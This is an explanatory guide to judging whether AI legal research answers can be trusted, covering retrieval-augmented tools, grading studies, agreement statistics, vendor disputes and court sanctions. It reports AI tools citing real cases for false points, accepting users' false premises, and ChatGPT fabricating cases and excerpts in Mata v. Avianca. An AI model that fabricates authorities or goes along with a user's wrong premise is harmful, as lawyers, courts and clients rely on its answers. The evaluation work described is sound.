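# How to evaluate whether AI legal research answers can be trusted and checked

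## What an AI legal research answer is and who must check it

An AI legal research assistant answers a lawyer's questions, typed in ordinary language, with a few paragraphs and links to the statutes, regulations and court decisions it cites in support. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States, and both have sold such assistants since late 2023. Lawyers also ask legal questions of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which may not have access to a legal database.

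### From question to answer

Most specialised assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare it to an open-book exam. To give the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a RAG system first looks up the case, whereas a model without documents relies on its training. That may work for a famous case, but for an obscure one the model can generate a plausible but wrong year.

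Before their formal evaluation in spring 2024, the researchers tried a question that illustrates the whole process, though they left it out of the results. They asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis assistant, about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions. For three decades that standard was the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and courts now apply a far more lenient test, rational basis review. The assistant answered with the undue burden test. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned but that describes *Casey*. LexisNexis has since replaced that version of the product, but an answer can still go wrong at the same steps.

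A mistake in the user's question can carry over into the answer. Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. The tool did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. Some systems also rewrite the question before they search, particularly in a conversation where "it" or "that rule" refers to something earlier. *The 3rd Place Solution of CCIR CUP 2025* (2025), which describes a Chinese legal RAG system, attributes 32% of the system's errors to misread questions, 28% to gaps in retrieval and 40% to generation. The generation errors include legally accurate answers that missed the user's concern or lacked the proper citation format, so these percentages don't reliably show where false statements come from.

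The system then retrieves documents, typically by converting the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetching the documents whose embeddings are closest. A close match can be legally irrelevant. For example, a case that discusses the undue burden test matches a question about abortion restrictions even if the test is no longer law. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by another judge. They suspect that the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the repeated word "judge" produced the match. Sometimes no document answers the question, because the point is new or unsettled.

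In the generation step, the language model writes an answer from the question and the retrieved passages. It can misread a passage, or rely on its training where the passage differs. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral has got back "any part" of the loan money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. The model can also answer when it should decline, an error that *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) labels "abstention failure". *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested for this by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided. Six language models, working without retrieval, picked a wrong option 38% to 86% of the time, even though "none of these" was available.

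A working link in a citation shows little more than that the cited document exists. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

The last layer is the citator, a service that shows whether a case or statute is still good law and how later courts treated it. Shepard's does this on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, where a red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. Because the flag applies to the case as a whole, a red-flagged case may still be sound on the point a lawyer needs. Conversely, *Reynolds* appeared in the abortion answer with a positive Shepard's symbol, although the rule taken from it was no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues also found the Westlaw tool repeating propositions from overruled cases without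 citing those cases. They suspect that the system added citations in a second pass and dropped the red-flagged ones. If so, lawyers received the claims most likely to be false without citations to check.

### Why law is hard to check

A user can catch an invented case by looking it up, but catching a real case cited for the wrong point takes much longer. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), the user has to open the source, decide whether the passage is the court's ruling or a remark without legal force, judge whether it is relevant and still valid, and compare it with the claim. Each step depends on rules about legal authority that don't appear in the text of a case.

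Courts in common-law countries follow precedent (*stare decisis*), but no court follows all of it. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Painter and Mayer, 2017), a handout from Georgetown's law school, distinguishes binding authority, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow. Whether a decision is binding depends on the court and on whether the issue falls under state or federal law. For example, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, binds the federal trial courts in its region, which includes California, but not California's state courts. Conversely, a federal court applying California law must accept the California Supreme Court's reading of it.

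Painter and Mayer give the example of a suspected pickpocket arrested in Virginia, whom the police question without mentioning the right to a lawyer. On the theft charge, the decisions of Virginia's appeals courts bind the state trial judge. On the constitutional issue, the decisions of the US Supreme Court bind the judge, and rulings by lower federal courts are only persuasive. So a citation that is right for one lawyer can be wrong for another with the same question in a different court, or for the same lawyer on another issue in the same case.

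Even in a binding opinion, only the holding binds later courts. The holding is what the court decided on the issue before it. Remarks on other matters are dicta, which later courts may ignore. Research databases contain "unpublished" opinions too, but most federal appeals courts treat their own as merely persuasive (Schafer, 2018, *Federal Law Federal Courts and Binding and Persuasive Authority*). Opinions also recount the facts, the ruling under appeal and the losing side's arguments, and an accurate quotation from any of these can appear to support a false claim. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the opinion in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down.

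Legal authority can also become outdated. A court can abandon a precedent on one point and leave the rest standing, and a full appeals court can replace a ruling by three of its own judges. Legislatures amend statutes, which can make an accurate account of an old case misleading. AI tools sometimes catch these changes. Magesh and colleagues asked about a filing deadline under the False Claims Act, using a question based on a 2010 Supreme Court case. Congress had changed the statute after that case, and Lexis+ AI identified the outdated premise and cited the amended section. But *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that errors of time and structure are now typical. Earlier systems invented citations wholesale, whereas RAG systems tend to cite real documents anachronistically or incompletely. An example would be quoting a clause without the exception that follows it.

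Omissions are even harder to check for. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) separates errors of commission, such as a misstated holding, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that never appears. A checker can compare a misstated holding with the record, but can find a missing case only by redoing the research, because nothing in the answer points to it. A New York judge whom Williams cites calls this a major problem in AI-generated filings, which ignore the state appeals court whose decisions control.

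### Correctness, checkability and trust

People who ask whether an answer is "reliable" may mean any of several properties, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The answer is factually right and relevant to the question |
| Traceability | A reader can follow each claim back to a text that supports it |
| Auditability | Someone other than the tool can retrace and check the answer, judged by what they manage to do |
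| Perceived auditability | Users describe the answer as checkable |
| Trust | An attitude toward the tool |
| Reliance | The behaviour of acting on its output |

An AI answer can be correct even if its citation doesn't support it. Magesh and colleagues use the example "The right to same sex marriage is protected under the U.S. Constitution." The sentence is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. It is still correct but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, and ungrounded if it has no citation. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Their legal standard for groundedness requires the source to support the claim and be the right authority for it. Computer scientists often call an answer grounded if it is faithful to whatever documents the system retrieved, and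 the abortion answer might have met that standard.

Traceability does not guarantee auditability either. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* treats a verifiable link between claim and evidence as one requirement and inspectable retrieval as another. A tool meets the first but fails the second if a lawyer can open every case it cited but cannot see what it searched or passed over. Whether people can check an answer also depends on who they are and how long they have, so the framework asks that representative legal professionals successfully verify answers within realistic time limits. A lawyer's impression that a page full of links would be easy to check does not meet that standard.

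Research on how people work with automation distinguishes trust from reliance. Williams explains that trust is one of several influences on reliance, along with perceived risk and self-confidence. A lawyer may distrust a tool and still paste its answer into a brief the night before a deadline, while a colleague who trusts the same tool opens every case it cites. Courts and bar associations regulate reliance, and Williams found that the documents imposing duties on New York lawyers do not invoke trust. The duties call for appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

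### Who has to check

The lawyer who signs a court filing must check any AI research answer it relies on. That duty was settled law before chatbots existed, and its best-known application to AI came in a passenger's suit against the airline Avianca over a knee injury. Avianca argued that the passenger had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he asked ChatGPT for decisions that would extend the deadline, and it generated fake ones. Schwartz looked for the full text of one of them, could not find it, and cited it anyway. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, read the filing for style and signed it without opening any of the cases. When the airline's lawyers and then the court could not find the decisions, the two men submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated.

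In June 2023 the federal judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted them for abandoning the "gatekeeping role" that Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives to lawyers. Under that rule, anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, gives the penalty as $5,000, plus letters to the client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The entry lists ten fabricated authorities and seven misrepresented ones, so this early case already included the subtler error of misrepresenting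 an authority.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It grew from about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 on November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir found there in October, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

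Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. Some of that fall may be due to delays in finding recent decisions. Demir's figures imply 939 matters from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so older decisions are still being added. The database also contains only errors that somebody caught.

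Professional bodies and courts have responded mainly by restating the duty to check, as the American Bar Association did in Formal Opinion 512 of 2024. As Williams summarises it, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. They may verify less where earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool's results. Evaluating the tool is therefore part of the duty, though Williams argues that the evidence this requires barely exists.

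New York went further in 2026, though not quite as far as some summaries suggest. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of title 22 of the state's regulations (22 NYCRR), in force since June 1. Under its policy, courts should not prohibit the use of AI to prepare court papers, and filers should not have to disclose it. A stricter model rule, which individual courts may adopt, requires anyone who uses AI for a filing, lawyer or not, to "carefully review the paper" and check independently that none of the cases, statutes or other matter in it is made up. The signature certifies that this review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it did not. Where a judge has not adopted the model rule, a signature still certifies under older rules that the paper contains no false material statement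 of fact and no frivolous argument.

The model rule's certification covers fabricated material, while a real case that the filer has misread falls under the older, general duties. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a Florida rule change that covers both by requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed a similar requirement.

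An evaluation follows roughly the order in which these problems arise. Legal experts grade a sample of answers, and checkers compare the citations with the legal record and trace individual claims to the passages they rely on. Automated scoring extends the grading to more answers than experts have time to read. Researchers then study how long lawyers need to reach a checked answer, whether they trust the tool and find it checkable, and how many wrong answers they catch. A firm or court can use the results to decide which research tasks, if any, to give the tool.

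## Grading answers with legal experts

Expert grading is the most direct way to find out how often an AI legal research assistant is right. Lawyers or law librarians ask the tool a set of questions, read each answer and the sources it cites, and label the answer. In a careful study, the researchers register the questions and define each label in writing before collecting any answers. The graders don't know which tool produced an answer or how another grader scored it. The researchers then measure how often the graders agree and report how much chance could have affected the results.

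The percentages in the two main public studies are out of date because vendors have changed their products since the tests, but the methods still apply. Magesh and colleagues ran their questions between March and May 2024 and published the final article in 2025. *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, used answers from July 2025. The two studies define a good answer differently, which matters to anyone reading their scores.

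### Choosing the questions

A tool's score depends heavily on what the graders ask. Magesh and colleagues used 202 questions of four types.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful-death suit over a plane crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
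| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from the owner of solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named case? |

The researchers took 20 questions word for word from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, and 20 from a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the other 162. They made the set hard on purpose, because lawyers need research most on hard questions and because vendors had claimed they had dealt with hallucination. Only the vendors know what lawyers typically ask, so the researchers don't offer the rates they found as estimates for everyday use.

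They also registered the questions with an outside research registry on March 22, 2024, the day they began running them. Preregistration stops researchers from dropping questions a tool answers well or adding more of the kind it gets wrong. It doesn't make the questions representative, and it can't keep them secret from the vendor, because researchers can test a closed product only by typing the questions into it. The vendor can then fix those particular answers, and Magesh and colleagues warn that such fixes wouldn't show that the underlying problem had gone away.

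Each question also needs enough context to have one right answer. The testing company Resaro examined LawNet AI, the research assistant of the Singapore Academy of Law, and reported in *Grounding Legal Research* that small changes in how testers framed a legal question could change the correct answer. One Vals question, for example, asked whether a California provision gives a right of rescission or triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The law firm that supplied the question had securities in mind. The lawyers in the study understood this and scored 100%, but some AI products thought the question was about real estate, and the AI scores ranged from 3% to 80%. The question is realistic because lawyers do talk like this, but a low score on it is weak evidence of how well a tool finds law.

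Answer keys written by legal experts can also contain errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. It took the correct answers from a survey that teams of attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. One of the tools was STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped build. In 181 cases, STARA reported a provision that the survey didn't list. The researchers read the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of those cases, which raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. Many of the remaining disagreements came from vague questions. For example, Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and the question didn't specify whether expired rules count.

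### Turning an answer into a label

Magesh and colleagues grade each answer in two stages. They first label it correct, incorrect or a refusal, counting irrelevant replies as refusals. If it is correct, they then check its citations and label it grounded, misgrounded or ungrounded, as defined earlier. They combine the results into three final labels.

| Is the answer right? | Do the citations support it? | Final label |
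|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes (grounded) | Accurate |
| Correct | Key claims have no citation (ungrounded) | Incomplete |
| Correct | The source doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply (misgrounded) | Hallucinated |
| Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

An ungrounded answer escapes the worst label because it makes no false assertion. It merely lacks the authorities a lawyer needs.

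The Lexis+ AI answer about the fictional Judge Wilgarten shows why a grader has to do more than confirm that the cited cases exist. The answer would pass that check, because *Luther v. Locke* is a real decision of a federal court in Virginia. But the answer described the case as an appeal from a decision of Judge Ellis, and a third judge, Brinkema, wrote the opinion. Under these labels, the answer is incorrect and therefore hallucinated.

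Under these rules, a single inaccurate statement makes the whole answer incorrect, even if its conclusion is right. An answer that covers only part of the question still counts as correct if everything in it is true. Lawyers who worry about missing a controlling case would want a harsher rule for omissions. The researchers also concede that groundedness may be a matter of degree. They marked citations to overruled cases as misgrounded, though such a case might still give a lawyer a starting point for research.

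When graders label whole answers, an answer with one bad claim out of ten gets the same label as an answer with ten. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, proposes grading claims instead. For each claim that matters to the outcome, the grader would ask whether the authority justifies it, given the jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. The grader would also consider authority the tool left out. This would locate errors more precisely but require many more judgments per answer.

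### Collecting and grading the answers

Magesh and colleagues pasted each question into the product's chat window and saved the whole response with the documents it referred to. For comparison, they sent the same questions to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, without access to any legal database. They told it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" so that its answers would be comparable with those of the legal tools. These instructions may also have led GPT-4 to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

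Evaluators should record the date, version and settings, because the same product can give different answers to the same question. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 of their questions in two ways, once as a survey of every state and once for three states at a time. Twelve of the 24 answers changed. Accuracy on those questions was 66% with the survey of every state and 83% with three states at a time. Vals AI submitted each question at least three times to reduce this sort of variation.

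Blind grading can mean hiding the product's identity or hiding other people's grades. Hiding the product's identity keeps a grader's opinion of a brand from affecting the score. Vals AI removed identifying details from the answers, including links into the vendors' own databases. Graders could still follow links to public sources, but couldn't follow the database links as a customer would. In the Stanford-led study, one of three graders labelled each answer, and a fourth then relabelled 48 of them without seeing the first labels or talking to the other graders. The fourth grader had only the written instructions, so this tested whether the definitions were clear enough for someone else to apply.

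### Measuring agreement between graders

The fourth grader gave the same final label as the first in 41 of the 48 cases (85.4%). Graders would agree on some cases by chance alone, and they do so more often when one label is much more common than the rest.

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and two graders each mark 90% of its answers "right" at random, without reading them. Both will say "right" for 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both will say "wrong" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They agree on 82% while knowing nothing. Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

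κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for graders who agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 for graders who always agree. If real graders agreed on 85.4% of that tool's answers, kappa would be only about 0.19. Magesh and colleagues used three labels, none nearly as common, and their published figures imply that graders would agree by chance about 37% of the time. Kappa is then (0.854 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.77, the value they report. They call this substantial agreement, and it is in line with similar hand-graded legal studies.

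Because the sample of 48 is small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. A second expert gave about one answer in seven a different label, so the label on any single answer is less certain than the overall rate, where disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out. Kappa doesn't show that the graders were right, because two lawyers can agree on the same mistake, such as believing that an overruled case is still good law.

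Vals AI had at least two people score every answer and averaged their scores, with a third checking each zero. It didn't publish a kappa or any other measure of agreement between graders, though one of its examples suggests readers might want one. Asked for the 2025–2026 limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT didn't try to answer and suggested the Federal Election Commission's website instead, but the graders gave it half a point on average, "for unknown reasons" in Vals AI's words.

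### What the 2024 tests found

The first version of the Stanford-led study, in May 2024, tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a limited Thomson Reuters product that draws only on practice articles by the company's own lawyers. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the criticism of the decision to test Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers had quoted a Westlaw executive, Mike Dahn, as saying that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", but he was talking about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which they hadn't tested. Between May 23 and 27 they ran the questions on that product too. It hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also gave accurate answers more than twice as often.

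| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

(The researchers also give Westlaw's accuracy as 41% in one place, and the Practical Law figures add up to 98%.) GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so the legal products did better than a general model that had no documents to draw on.

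Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, but Practical Law avoided many errors by not giving a usable answer. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI, 44% from Westlaw and 47% from Practical Law were hallucinated. Reporting only the hallucination rate therefore favors tools that often fail to answer, while reporting only accuracy doesn't distinguish refusals from false answers.

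Longer answers are also more likely to count as wrong, because a single false statement is enough. Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's longer answers partly explain its higher error rate, and a rough calculation supports them. If errors fall evenly through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers from 219 to 350 words would raise its error rate from 17% to about 26% (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). That is a little over half of the gap between the two products. Other differences, such as how well each system uses what it retrieves, would have to explain the rest.

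The graders' notes on causes fit that explanation. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations but 28% of Lexis+ AI's, where poor retrieval was the most common cause at 47%. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited a relevant document but misread it, stating that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they made in the online game *Second Life*. The cited passage described an announcement by the game's owner, who was the defendant.

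Hallucination rates were high even on general research questions, and slightly higher on questions about a particular place or time. The tools did best on questions with a false premise. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the user's mistake, and a tendency to agree with the user contributed to 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and none of Westlaw's. Later summaries sometimes suggest otherwise. For example, LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a law librarian's review, cites the study when warning about AI that "agrees with you even when you're wrong".

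### The vendors' replies

LexisNexis disputed the results in a statement by its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, which Legal Dive printed. Pfeifer said the company's own analysis "suggests a much lower rate of hallucination", but gave no figure. He also said the company had released an improved retrieval system in late April 2024 that addressed many of the problems. The researchers finished their Lexis+ AI questions on April 22, so they probably tested the older system. The 17% rate therefore may not apply to later versions, though Pfeifer's statement doesn't show what their rate was.

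The rest of the reply depends on how "hallucination" is defined. Pfeifer repeated that Lexis+ AI "delivers hallucination-free linked legal citations", and explained that "linked" means the user can open the reference through a hyperlink. If a citation has no link, the company couldn't validate it against its database. By that definition, a hallucination is a citation to something that doesn't exist, so *Luther v. Locke* isn't one. Magesh and colleagues also count false statements and unsupported claims. Both sides could be right by their own measure, but a lawyer who relies on an answer needs the broader one.

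Thomson Reuters hadn't settled on a definition either. One executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined it in a press release as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". According to TaxProf Blog, Dahn thanked the researchers after the Westlaw results came out and proposed working with them on benchmarks, but maintained that internal tests showed lower rates. To compare an internal rate with a public one, a buyer would need to know which questions the company asked and what it counted as an error.

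### How far chance could move the numbers

A different set of 202 equally good questions could have given a noticeably different rate. The usual estimate of this sampling error starts from the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of questions. For a rate of 17% on 202 questions, it is √(0.17 × 0.83 / 202), or about 2.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way, from 12% to 22%.

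The interval for Westlaw's 33% runs from about 27% to 39%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the products is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences within a question type could more easily be due to chance. For example, there were only 22 false-premise questions, so a rate of 17% among them would have an interval of about 16 points either way.

Precise estimates take a lot of work when experts read every answer. To narrow the interval around 17% to 2 points either way, researchers would need about 1,350 questions for each tool. Even with only 200 questions, the Vals study required about 2,000 gradings, because two graders read each answer in five sets.

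The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. It doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key, disagreements between graders, later changes to the product or, most importantly, the difference between a deliberately hard set of questions and the ones a particular firm asks.

### The Vals study

Vals AI designed its study to look more like everyday practice. Law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, supplied 200 questions about US law, along with model answers and expected sources. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers from an American firm answered the questions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

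Graders scored each answer on accuracy (up to 3 points, 50% of the final score), authoritativeness (up to 3 points, 40%) and appropriateness (up to 2 points, 10%). Authoritativeness meant relevant and valid citations, including those in the model answer. Appropriateness covered whether the answer was clear enough to send to a colleague or client. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

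ChatGPT's accuracy score of 80% matched the average for the legal products. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher on citations. All the participants except ChatGPT did much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, where scores averaged 14 points lower.

These percentages are averages of points, so they don't show how many answers contain errors or how serious the errors are, which a lawyer would want to know. LLRX misreads accuracy of 78% to 81% as meaning that "roughly one in five responses contains errors". An answer with a minor error or omission still gets 2 points out of 3, so a tool could average 80% by giving flawless answers to 80% of the questions and worthless ones to the rest, or by giving flawless answers to 40% and slightly flawed ones to the other 60%.

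Another problem is that the Vals study's weighting lets an answer with no usable citation score 60%. If the answer states the law correctly and clearly, it gets the full 50% for accuracy and the full 10% for appropriateness, but nothing for authoritativeness. Magesh and colleagues would never call that answer accurate. They would class it as incomplete if the citations are missing, or hallucinated if the citations don't support the claims. Worse, an answer that gets the law wrong can score 50% in the Vals study if it is clear and cites everything in the model answer.

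| Answer | Vals score | Label under Magesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear, no citations | 60% | Incomplete |
| Correct and clear, citations that don't support it | 60% | Hallucinated |
| Wrong but clear, with the expected citations | 50% | Hallucinated |

A weighted average can help rank products. The separate scores are more informative for deciding how much to check, as is the share of answers that fall below an acceptable level on any one of them.

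The comparison with lawyers also needs care, because the study measures closeness to a model answer. The lawyers scored lower than the AI products on average but had fewer zeros, and Vals AI thinks their shorter answers left out elements that the model answers required. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers gave the general rule with one weak case and scored 18%. A client could have needed those exceptions, so the lawyers' answer had a fault beyond brevity. But lawyers who could ask the client a question first might have written something different.

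Vals AI also reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions by an average of 31 points, and that when the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9 points. If these were averages over all the products, AI would lead by about 21 points overall, not the 5 to 9 in the overall scores. Perhaps the company compared the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question. The overall scores are safer to rely on.

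Every product got each question as a single prompt, mostly through a software interface, with no follow-up and none of its special workflows. This was fair in that all faced the same task, but lawyers often refine a question after seeing the first answer. This setup may have hurt the tools most on the one question that called for a 50-state survey, where Counsel Stack timed out. Vals AI says that a dedicated survey workflow should do much better. The prompts also specified where to look ("Search California primary law"), which made it easier to find the right sources.

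The answer key was partly out of date by the time Vals AI collected the answers in July. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The model answer listed three as of March 2025 and noted that Colorado's law would end on July 1. ChatGPT named the two states whose laws were still in effect, though it cited no primary law. Vals AI also found that two questions named the wrong jurisdiction. It corrected one and ran it again, but had to discard the other because it no longer had access to the products.

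The largest doubt about the Vals results comes from missing vendors, which could withdraw their products before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were absent. Vals AI says that some vendors had signed up for legal research as part of an earlier study and dropped out when it became a separate study. Outsiders don't know whether poor scores played a part, but if vendors are more likely to leave when they do badly, the published range makes the market look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

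Chance also affects these scores. If every answer were either right or wrong, a score of 76% on 200 questions would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. Partial credit and giving every tool the same questions both reduce this uncertainty somewhat. Even so, the 4-point gap between the best and worst AI products is weak evidence for choosing one over another.

### Tests of current products

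Neither study covers the research assistants that most large American firms can now buy. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the Stanford-led tests came before LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August. Williams observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, cover different tasks, and test particular tools at one point in time.

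The closest thing to a successor is a March 2026 study by Afane and colleagues, which tests survey tools from both market leaders, including one that is part of Protégé. It covers only questions about whether a state's law contains a given provision, a narrow kind of research. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" to every question.

Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the government survey, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong according to that survey. Lexis+ AI gave fewer wrong "yes" answers (31%) but found only 29% of the provisions. A lawyer using Westlaw's tool would waste time looking for laws that don't exist, while one using Lexis+ AI would miss most of the relevant provisions.

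These figures may understate how well the commercial tools performed relative to STARA, which the researchers put at 92%. They corrected the answer key thoroughly only for STARA, because Westlaw's 596 apparent false positives were too many to check by hand. In a sample from three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 turned out to be right. A full correction could also lower a tool's score, since it would lose credit for answering "no" where the government's lawyers had missed a provision. Westlaw's tool also accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. That limit is part of the product, but it makes the comparison less even.

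Vals AI has moved toward testing the underlying models. In its *Legal Research Bench*, a language model grades the answers against checklists written by legal experts, with an average of 9.35 required items per question. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 55.77%. This is much lower than the 80% accuracy of 2025, but the measure is far stricter. A model with a 94% chance of satisfying each item independently would pass only about 56% of questions with nine or ten items.

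Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law. As of October 28, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 75.44%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.14%. With so few questions, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Results like these help in choosing a model, but they don't show how a commercial product built on one will perform, because the product adds its own database, search and citation system.

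There seems to be no public, expert-graded test of how well the current versions of CoCounsel and Protégé answer open-ended research questions. A firm that wants to know their error rate will probably have to grade answers itself, and a small trial can make the tools look more reliable than they are. Even if the firm finds no errors in the answers to 50 representative questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

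## Checking citations against the legal record

Expert graders spend much of their time opening the sources that an answer cites. Software can do part of this work, including running the simplest checks on every citation, but harder checks still need a reader who understands the case.

| Check | Who or what can do it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A free database lookup | Real sources that don't support the claim |
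| Is the quotation exact? | A text search of the opinion | Accurate quotations of a dissent or a losing argument |
| Is the source fairly described? | Someone who reads the relevant part, or an AI model with more errors | A fair description attached to the wrong claim |
| Does it support this claim? | A lawyer, with some help from AI models | Later changes in the law |
| Is it still good law here? | A citator, and a lawyer who knows which court is involved | Authority that the answer never mentions |

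It makes sense to confirm that a case exists before reading it closely. According to UNC Law Library, courts similarly distinguish plainly fake cases or quotations from the trickier misstatements of real cases.

### Finding the source

A program can look up an American case citation because it identifies where the case is published. For example, "576 U.S. 644" means volume 576 of the *United States Reports*, page 644, where *Obergefell v. Hodges* begins. Free Law Project (2024), a nonprofit that runs the free case database CourtListener, launched a service that looks up the citations in a whole document. The service covered nearly ten million citations at first and now covers more than 18 million.

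Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* accepts about 50 pages at a time and looks up as many as 250 citations, according to its documentation. It reports each one as found, not found, ambiguous or unrecognisable. For example, "1 H. 150" is ambiguous because it matches one case in an Ohio series and another in a Hawaii one. Lawyers who don't write software can paste single citations into a free web page. Hicks explains that they can also connect CourtListener to an AI assistant so that the assistant looks up real cases.

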